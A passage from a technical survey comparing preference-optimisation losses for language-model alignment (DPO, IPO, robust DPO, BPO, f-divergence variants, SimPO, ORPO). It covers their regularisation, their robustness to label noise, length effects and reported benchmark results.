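| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0, 1-u)^2$ | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | −7.39 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.001 |

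Training widens the margin where the slope of the loss is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. The losses differ most on pairs that are already well ordered. The logistic loss keeps widening their margins, but more and more weakly. The hinge loss has no effect on a pair once its margin reaches 1. The squared loss moves the margin back towards 1, and it narrows a margin of 4 three times as strongly as it widens a margin of 0. On badly misordered pairs, the exponential loss has the steepest slope. The Savage loss is flatter at a margin of −2 than at 0, which helps if most such pairs are mislabelled.

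The hinge loss in the table simplifies SLiC-HF, a 2023 method. According to Liu and colleagues, the original applies the hinge to the difference between the two log-probabilities, without a reference model. It also adds a term that raises the log-probability of a good response, taken either from the supervised data or from the model's own best-ranked candidates. This term partly serves the same purpose as the reference model in DPO.

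Close to the reference model, the smooth losses are nearly interchangeable. Expanding $f$ around zero gives

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2.$$

The linear term widens the log-ratio difference and the quadratic term holds it near zero. They balance at $h = 1/\beta$ for the squared loss and at $h = 2/\beta$ for the logistic loss. DPO, which uses the logistic loss, is therefore more weakly regularised from the start than the squared loss at the same $\beta$, and comparing the two at a single $\beta$ mostly measures this difference in regularisation.

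### IPO and unanimous preferences

The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO). Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it because they thought DPO's regularisation fails when judges agree. They start from an objective that contains no reward, only the probability that judges prefer one response to another:

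$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\ \Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big) - \tau\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses in the data, $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

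The log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising the probability that judges prefer a response from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability for every positive value of $\tau$, and the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The optimal log-ratio difference becomes

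$$h^*(y, y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau},$$

where $p^*(y \succ \mu)$ is the average probability that judges prefer $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$. To turn this into a loss on recorded preferences, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each pair in both orders. The target is $1/\tau$ for the order that matches the label and 0 for the reverse. Adding the two squared errors and completing the square leaves, up to a constant factor and a constant term,

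$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left( h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2.$$

The version in the table of slopes has its minimum at $h = 1/\beta$, so it matches this one when $\beta = 2\tau$.

Suppose many judges compare two responses to a prompt, and the two responses are equally common in the data. With $\tau = 0.1$, each label sets a target of 5 in favour of the chosen response. If the first response is chosen in 75% of the labels, the average target is $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times (-5) = 2.5$.

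| Share of judges preferring $y_w$ | Optimal $h$ for DPO, β = 0.1 | Optimal $h$ for IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

The two columns use the same coefficient, but its scale differs between the losses. Even for preferences close to 50%, DPO's optimum is four times as large as IPO's, and a smaller $\tau$ would close that gap. However, no choice of $\tau$ changes the rate at which IPO's optimum grows relative to its own size as the preference strengthens. Between 75% and 99%, DPO's optimum roughly quadruples while IPO's doubles, and IPO's never exceeds $1/(2\tau)$.

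The table also suggests that unanimity is only the extreme case of the problem. A log-ratio difference of 46 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about $10^{20}$, so the model would almost never produce the rejected response, even though one judge in a hundred preferred it. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum would be 4.6 and the odds would change by a factor of 99, so much of the problem comes from the small values of $\beta$ that developers use.

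Tang and colleagues repeat an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with three responses, where the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. DPO moves the first response's probability towards 100% whatever the value of $\beta$. The squared loss with $\beta = 1$ converges to probabilities of about 56%, 29% and 15%.

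IPO bounds the margin, but it sets the same target for every labelled pair, whether the rejected response is slightly less polite or complete gibberish. Its optimum also depends on $\mu$, since a response's average win rate is lower when the data contain stronger competing responses. By contrast, under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum for a pair depends only on the rewards of its two responses.

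### Pairs with a single label

Large groups of judges are rarely unanimous, but most datasets record only one judgement per pair, so the observed preference rate is either 100% or 0%, even if 80% of people would prefer the first response. With three labels for such a pair, all three would still agree 52% of the time. Wills and colleagues prove that the logistic loss is lowest where the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, which is plus or minus infinity when the observed rate is 100% or 0%. Their analysis of misspecification assumes that true preferences are never certain, and they derive their finite-sample bounds for scores clipped to a fixed range.

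Margins grow without limit only if training runs forever and the network can fit every pair separately. In practice, early stopping keeps margins finite, and DPO's shrinking weight slows their growth sharply. If a pair's margin grew at a rate proportional to its weight, it would take about seven times as long to reach 4 as to reach 2, and about 50 times as long to reach 8 as to reach 4. The policy can still end up far from the reference model, because with $\beta = 0.1$ a margin of 4 is already a log-ratio difference of 40.

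Limited networks help in a different way. One set of parameters has to fit all the pairs, so similar pairs act as repeated labels for one another. Suppose that a thousand pairs each set a long answer against a short one, that judges chose the long answer in 700 of them, and that the network can distinguish the answers only by length. It then minimises the loss by predicting a 70% chance that the long answer is preferred in every pair, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 8.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. A larger network that recognises each pair individually can fit all thousand labels exactly, and IPO's argument then applies in full. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that DPO's lack of an explicit regulariser can cause trouble if the policy class is expressive enough, and adds a KL penalty to the preference loss as a remedy.

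RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits. This keeps the reward gap moderate instead of infinite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as an observation about practice and do not test it on language models.

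### Mislabelled pairs

Some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model this by assuming that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being flipped. These flips are in addition to the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already describes, in which judges often disagree about close pairs and rarely about obvious ones. Random flips are equally likely for both kinds of pair. With one label per pair, a developer has little information to distinguish random flips from ordinary disagreement.

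Practitioners first turned to label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta).$$

The gradient weight falls from $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ to $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta) - \varepsilon$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta h_\theta) = 1-\varepsilon$, which is a finite optimum of

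$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

even for a pair with a single label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ this is 22. Beyond that point the weight is negative and training narrows the margin, as it does under the squared loss.

Smoothing limits the margin but does not undo the flips. Suppose that 90% of judges truly prefer the first response and that 10% of labels are then flipped. The recorded rate is 82%, and ordinary DPO fits 82%. Smoothing mixes in another 10% of reversed labels and fits 76%, which is further from the truth. Chowdhury and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term and rescale:

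$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels, so its optimum in the example is back at 90%. The correction requires the flip rate, which the theory assumes the developer knows. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation.

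Since $-\log\sigma(-u)$ equals $-\log\sigma(u) + u$, smoothing adds $\varepsilon$ times the margin to DPO's loss, and the robust version subtracts $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the margin. The robust weight therefore exceeds DPO's by a constant, 0.125 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and does not fall to zero as the margin grows. On a pair with a single label, the robust loss decreases without limit as the margin grows. The loss is correct on average over many labels, but it worsens the overfitting that IPO targets. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming bounded parameters.

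For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of $d$ features, up to normalisation, Chowdhury and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's. If the sampled pairs vary along every feature direction, the shortfall after training on $n$ pairs is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

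Here $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the features that other policies would use, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. Noise multiplies the bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%. Because the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, matching the bound for clean data takes about 1.6, 2.8 and 25 times as many pairs at these rates. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the labels become uninformative and the bound grows without limit. For neural networks, the corresponding bound on the parameters contains a term that does not vanish as the data grow. The linear result therefore indicates how the difficulty grows with noise, but it guarantees nothing about a real language model.

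In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues followed the IMDb film-review test that Rafailov and colleagues had used for DPO. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and trained on 10,000 of them, with 40% of the labels flipped. The mean rewards after 1,000 steps were as follows.

| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
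| DPO | 0.88 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The robust loss's success is unsurprising because the test closely matches the theory's assumptions, with uniform flips at an extreme rate. IPO's result is more informative. It did poorly despite its bounded target, probably because so many contradictory labels shrink every target towards zero and the policy learns too little. When Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same changes to the reward model in PPO training, smoothing raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87 and the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94.

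On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama-2-7B and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, robust DPO's win rate was 51% higher than the supervised model's, while DPO's was 46% higher and smoothing's 39% higher. The methods rank in the same order, but robust DPO's gain over DPO is much smaller than at a 40% flip rate.

### DPO as ratio matching

IPO changes the policy at which the loss is lowest. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, keep DPO's optimum and change only the path towards it. They define two ratios for each pair:

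$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-\beta h_\theta}.$$

If 75% of judges prefer the chosen response, $R_{\text{data}}$ is one third. At DPO's optimum, the two ratios are equal for every pair. Because the ratios between a policy's probabilities determine the policy, matching them all recovers the optimal policy without a reward model or the sum $Z(x)$.

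Bregman preference optimisation (BPO) measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. Take any strictly convex function $F$, draw its tangent at $R_\theta$, and measure how far $F$ lies above the tangent at $R_{\text{data}}$:

$$F(R_{\text{data}}) - F(R_\theta) - F'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\text{data}} - R_\theta).$$

This gap is zero only when the ratios agree. Nobody can compute it directly, because the data contain labels and not preference probabilities. But weighting a pair by $R_{\text{data}}$ has the same effect on average as swapping its two responses, and a swap turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Kim and colleagues use this to obtain a loss that needs only recorded pairs:

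$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[ F'(R_\theta)R_\theta - F(R_\theta) - F'(1/R_\theta) \Big].$$

With $F(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)]$, the loss reduces to $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is the DPO loss. Other choices of $F$ correspond to older methods for estimating density ratios. *BSO* (2026) treats safety training as a density-ratio problem, and *TokenRatio* (2026) matches the ratios for individual tokens.

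For a single pair, every $F$ gives a gradient in the same direction, so $F$ controls only the gradient's weight. Kim and colleagues recommend a "scaled Basu's power divergence", which gives a margin $u$ the weight $(e^{-(\lambda+1)u} + e^{\lambda u})/4$, where the developer chooses $\lambda$. At $u = 0$ this weight is one half, as in DPO. At $u = 4$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 1.85, about a hundred times DPO's weight. Badly misordered pairs still receive the largest weights. But with a positive $\lambda$, the push to widen a well-ordered pair's margin grows once that margin is large, whereas IPO would narrow it. With many labels per pair, the contrary labels counteract this push and the optimum is the same as DPO's, but with only one label nothing counteracts it, and this loss too falls without limit as the margin grows.

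### Measured differences

Tang and colleagues (2024) ran what is still the widest controlled comparison. They trained summarisation models with all six losses in the table of slopes over a range of $\beta$ values, evaluating a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge. For each loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergences. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with the language model PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of $f$.

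They also checked whether these losses restrain the KL divergence. The quadratic term in the expansion penalises $h^2$ on the dataset's responses, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form averaged over the policy's own samples. With a large $\beta$, the two quantities rose together during training. With a small $\beta$, they were less closely linked, and the KL divergence could grow with little increase in the offline penalty. The logistic loss showed slightly larger swings than most of the others.

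Kim and colleagues report more recent results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They took the figures for existing methods from earlier papers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in both. The length-controlled column corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
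|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| SimPO with BPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

DPO scores higher than IPO on both AlpacaEval columns and lower on Arena-Hard. Samples of this size have a margin of error of three or four points, so only the five-point gap in raw win rate exceeds it. SLiC-HF does far worse, but it also lacks a reference model and adds an imitation term, so the hinge loss may not be the reason for its low score.

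The BPO row builds on SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response, so the fair comparison is with SimPO. BPO improves on it by between 1.5 and 4 points. On Mistral-7B, replacing DPO's loss with BPO's raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, the recommended version of BPO won 57% of comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 48.5%. Its responses were also more varied. Two older choices of $F$ gave win rates of 48.5% and 50.5%.

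DPO and BPO have the same optimum in these last two comparisons, so the gains must come from how a finite training run approaches it. The gains are also evidence that strong pressure on well-ordered pairs is not harmful in itself, at least over runs this short. However, Kim and colleagues used DPO's training settings for every loss in the Pythia test. Tang and colleagues found that different losses need different values of $\beta$, so part of the nine-point gap may be due to the shared value suiting some losses better than others.

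## Changing the divergence, the reference model and the treatment of length

The losses in the previous section all act on the same margin, $\beta h_\theta$. Researchers have also changed the margin itself by replacing the reverse KL with another divergence, by swapping or removing the reference model, and by correcting for length. Most report gains over DPO, but whether the gains are real depends on how well the DPO baseline was tuned, especially its $\beta$.

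### How much β and the reference model matter

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tülu 2, on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used each model's supervised version as its reference and scored the results by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: chosen response has higher implicit reward | Mistral: chosen response is more probable | Tülu 2: score |
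|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | – | 43.5% | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate text |

With 804 prompts, one-point differences between neighbouring rows are within sampling error, but the drop at the bottom of the table is not. The best values of $\beta$ are well below the usual 0.1 and close to the point where training fails. The implicit reward accuracy that DPO trainers log does not reveal this failure. At $\beta = 0.005$, Tülu 2 still ordered 75% of validation pairs correctly even though its text had degenerated.

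The best value also varies between set-ups. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO did best with 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, 0.05 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Reddit summaries, and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Their UltraFeedback runs made one pass of about 480 updates, while those of Liu and colleagues made up to 6,000 smaller updates. A weak penalty has less time to do harm in a shorter run, which may be why 0.003 was safe in the UltraFeedback runs even though 0.005 was ruinous in those of Liu and colleagues.

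Neither reference model generated the UltraFeedback responses. With unlimited comparisons this would not matter, because DPO's optimum does not depend on which model generated the responses. With a finite dataset, the loss constrains log-ratios only on responses that the policy might rarely produce. A small $\beta$ allows those log-ratios to become large, and the loss does not measure how the policy's own text changes. This is consistent with the weak relationship that Tang and colleagues found between the offline penalty and the KL divergence at small $\beta$.

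The reference model need not be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as the reference, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 20.6 and 34.4 on the same benchmark.

| Model trained | Own supervised version as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

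Each entry is the best result over several values of $\beta$. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the policy. Tülu 2, which is based on Llama 2, improved slightly with the Llama reference even though the two models tokenise text differently.

Part of the Mistral gain probably comes from imitating the reference model. At DPO's optimum, the log-odds between two responses equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, if 73% of judges prefer the same response in a pair, the log-odds shift by only 0.1, so the policy mostly learns to copy the reference model's ranking of the two responses. The Mistral policy reached 18.7 at this setting, close to the reference model's score.

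### Other divergences

DPO's log-ratio comes from the reverse KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, showed that many other penalties lead to a loss of the same kind, which they call f-DPO. An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions by taking their probability ratio $u$ for each response, applying a convex function $f$ that is zero where the ratio is 1, and averaging over the reference model:

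$$u(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad D_f = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\big(u(y)\big).$$

(This $f$ is unrelated to the loss function in the previous section.) The task is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta D_f$, subject to two constraints: the probabilities must sum to 1, and none may be negative. Give the first constraint a multiplier $\lambda$ and the second a multiplier $a(y) \geq 0$ for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

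$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\big(u(y)\big) + \lambda(x) - a(y).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The multiplier $a(y)$ differs between responses and would not cancel. However, it can be nonzero only if the optimal policy gives the response zero probability. If $f'(u)$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, the first sliver of probability is worth more than it costs for every response, so no response ends up at zero and every $a(y)$ vanishes. What remains is

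$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \lambda(x).$$

The loss replaces each log-ratio in DPO with $f'$ of the probability ratio. Wang and colleagues require the reference model to give every response some probability, and $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero. The chi-squared divergence fails because its $f'(u) = 2(u-1)$ is defined at zero, where it equals −2, so the optimal policy can give poor responses zero probability. Chi-squared preference optimisation avoids this problem by adding a KL term. Total variation also fails, because its $f'$ takes only two values and cannot be inverted.

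For the reverse KL, $f(u) = u\log u$ and $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, which gives DPO. For the forward KL, $f(u) = -\log u$ and $f'(u) = -1/u$, so the implicit reward is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the worse response about once in 22,000 samples under the reverse KL and about once in 21 under the forward KL.

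The next table gives the implicit reward, in units of $\beta$ and relative to a response whose probability has not changed. The last two columns give Wang and colleagues' results with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in the samples divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Divergence | Reward after a tenfold fall in probability | Reward after a tenfold rise | Alignment accuracy | Distinct-2 |
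|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | −2.3 | 2.3 | 67.2% | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −1.7 | 0.6 | 66.8% | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | −4.3 | 1.4 | 61.7% | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | −9.0 | 0.9 | 54.3% | 0.210 |

Diversity rises as accuracy falls. The shape of the forward-KL reward may explain why the policy learns so little from it. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen response's probability can never add more than 0.1 to the margin, while a 20-fold fall in the rejected response's probability adds 1.9 and cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.13. Over 300 tokens, a 20-fold fall is a change of only 0.01 in each token's log-probability, so the pair loses most of its weight before the policy has changed much. The Jensen–Shannon reward also has a ceiling, but it falls only logarithmically as the rejected response's probability falls, and training with it gives accuracy close to DPO's.

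These runs used older, small models and did not tune $\beta$ separately for each divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried six values of $\beta$ for the forward KL on mathematics. The forward KL averaged 26.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 28.4% with the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 30.2% and 32.8% for DPO, so tuning $\beta$ did not remove the loss in accuracy. They did not measure diversity, the reason to choose the forward KL.

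Wang and colleagues also prove a link with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The calibration errors of two policies differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. Since the error can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence passes one eighth. Their experiments are more useful here, and show that calibration worsened as training went on but declined less with a larger $\beta$.

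### A penalty on internal representations

Every divergence above compares the probabilities of exact token sequences. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" have no words in common but do the same job, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use this example to argue for a penalty on the network's internal representations. Their method, GANPO, adds a term to an existing preference loss:

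$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of last-layer activations when the policy and the reference model read the responses in the dataset. These distributions have no formula from which to compute a KL divergence, so GANPO trains a discriminator, a second network that predicts which model produced a given set of activations. If even the best discriminator does no better than chance, the two distributions are the same. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the policy to make it less accurate, as in generative adversarial networks. Jiang and colleagues use one discriminator for chosen responses and another for rejected ones.

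On AlpacaEval 2, GANPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 27.8% to 29.7% with Gemma2-2B and from 32.3% to 33.9% with Llama-3-8B. Adding GANPO to SimPO raised the win rate by 0.7 and 2.2 points respectively. Response lengths hardly changed. The gains are consistent but no larger than the one Liu and colleagues obtained for Mistral by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01. They also depend on the discriminator. DPO's gain with Gemma was obtained with a transformer discriminator, and a simpler network gave a win rate of 27.5%, slightly below plain DPO.

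GANPO's benefit was clearer when text was sampled more randomly. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit formatting instructions, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, and GANPO's fell less. The method needs extra networks and tuning, and using it with SimPO brings back the reference model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may also inherit defects in the reference model's representations. Because the activations come from the dataset's responses, the penalty, like DPO's loss, is not computed on text the policy generates.

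### Why length matters

A response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can add to its reward. If a 400-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token and a 100-token response averages 0.05, their total log-ratios are 8 and 5. The implicit reward ranks the longer response higher, although training has raised the log-probabilities of the shorter one's tokens more on average.

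The same sum affects training. If the 400-token response is the chosen one, raising the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01 increases $h$ by 3. This lowers the loss even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the longer response is the rejected one, lowering every token's log-probability has the same effect.

In practice, DPO models tend to write longer responses. The average output length of Liu and colleagues' Mistral model grew from 205 to 359. The end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, had the largest fall in probability of any token that appeared at least 100 times. Its probability fell further with a smaller $\beta$. Even a modest fall can make responses noticeably longer. If a model stops with probability 0.5 at each natural stopping place, it reaches two of them on average, and at 0.25 it reaches four.

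Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 to subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this charge gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn than when the chosen response is shorter. Even a small $\alpha$ has a large effect because $\beta$ is also small. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 300 tokens longer loses 0.3 in reward, and the optimal policy's odds of producing it fall by a factor of about 20. The partition function still cancels, so the policy remains the exact optimum of a modified RLHF objective.

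Length-normalised DPO, the version used for Tülu 3, divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response. In the example above, the values become 0.02 and 0.05, and the short response scores higher. These values are hundreds of times smaller than the sums, so $\beta$ has to be much larger. Normalisation also weakens the link with RLHF, because dividing the reward by length turns the prompt's constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ into $\beta \log Z(x)/|y|$, which cancels only between responses of equal length.

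### SimPO and ORPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, normalises by length and also removes the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

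The implicit reward is now $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token, which is also close to the quantity that guides generation. The target margin $\gamma$ is the lead in reward that the chosen response needs before the pair's weight falls to one half. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the required lead in average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ per token. If the chosen response averages −0.8 and the rejected one −1.2, the pair is in the right order, but the lead is only 0.4 and the weight is still 0.55. This target is demanding, because for two responses of 300 tokens, a lead of 0.5 per token makes the chosen response about $10^{65}$ times as probable as the rejected one. The logistic loss keeps widening the lead even after the target is reached.

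SimPO can be seen as length-normalised DPO with a reference model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This model assigns every response the same average log-probability, so the reference terms cancel when two responses are compared.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues proposed in the same year, was meant to replace supervised fine-tuning as well. It starts from the untuned base model and adds a ranking term to the supervised loss. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that $\log \bar p$ is the average log-probability. Then

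$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1-\bar p(y_w)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\right).$$

If $\bar p$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their logarithms differ by 0.41. The supervised term is 0.69 and the ranking term, with $\lambda = 1$, is 0.51. Odds differ from probabilities mainly when the model is confident. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.12 in log-probability but by 0.81 in log-odds. Without averaging over tokens, the odds of a long response would almost equal its probability, because its total probability is so small.

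### What holds the policy in place without a reference model

ORPO's supervised term ties the policy to the chosen responses, which hurt performance in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The original ORPO reached 14.8%. Running supervised fine-tuning first and then applying the full ORPO loss gave 13.4%. Dropping the supervised term from the second stage raised the win rate to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

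One argument for dropping ORPO's supervised term is that it is redundant, because the ranking term, written out, already contains $-\log \bar p(y_w)$. But the ranking term depends only on the difference between two log-odds, so both responses can become less likely without increasing it. Without the supervised term, ORPO, like SimPO, has no explicit term that keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy stays close because developers use low learning rates and short runs, and because each pair's weight shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows.

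Liu and colleagues tested removing the reference model without replacing it. They trained the Mistral model on the difference between the total log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, without normalising by length. This is equivalent to RLHF with a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. The best score was 12.8, compared with DPO's 16.3, and the average output length rose to 745. Reaching that score required a $\beta$ of 100. At that value, the loss on a pair falls to nearly zero almost as soon as the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one, which limits how far the policy moves.

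They also replaced the reference model's probabilities with those it gives a response without the prompt. The score was 13.6 and the average length 389. Even without the prompt, the reference model supplies a baseline for every token, which seems to be enough to prevent most of the growth in length.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses under one procedure, with supervised fine-tuning followed by a single pass over the preference pairs. They added a $\beta$ to the methods that lacked one and searched at least six values for each method, usually with three or four learning rates.

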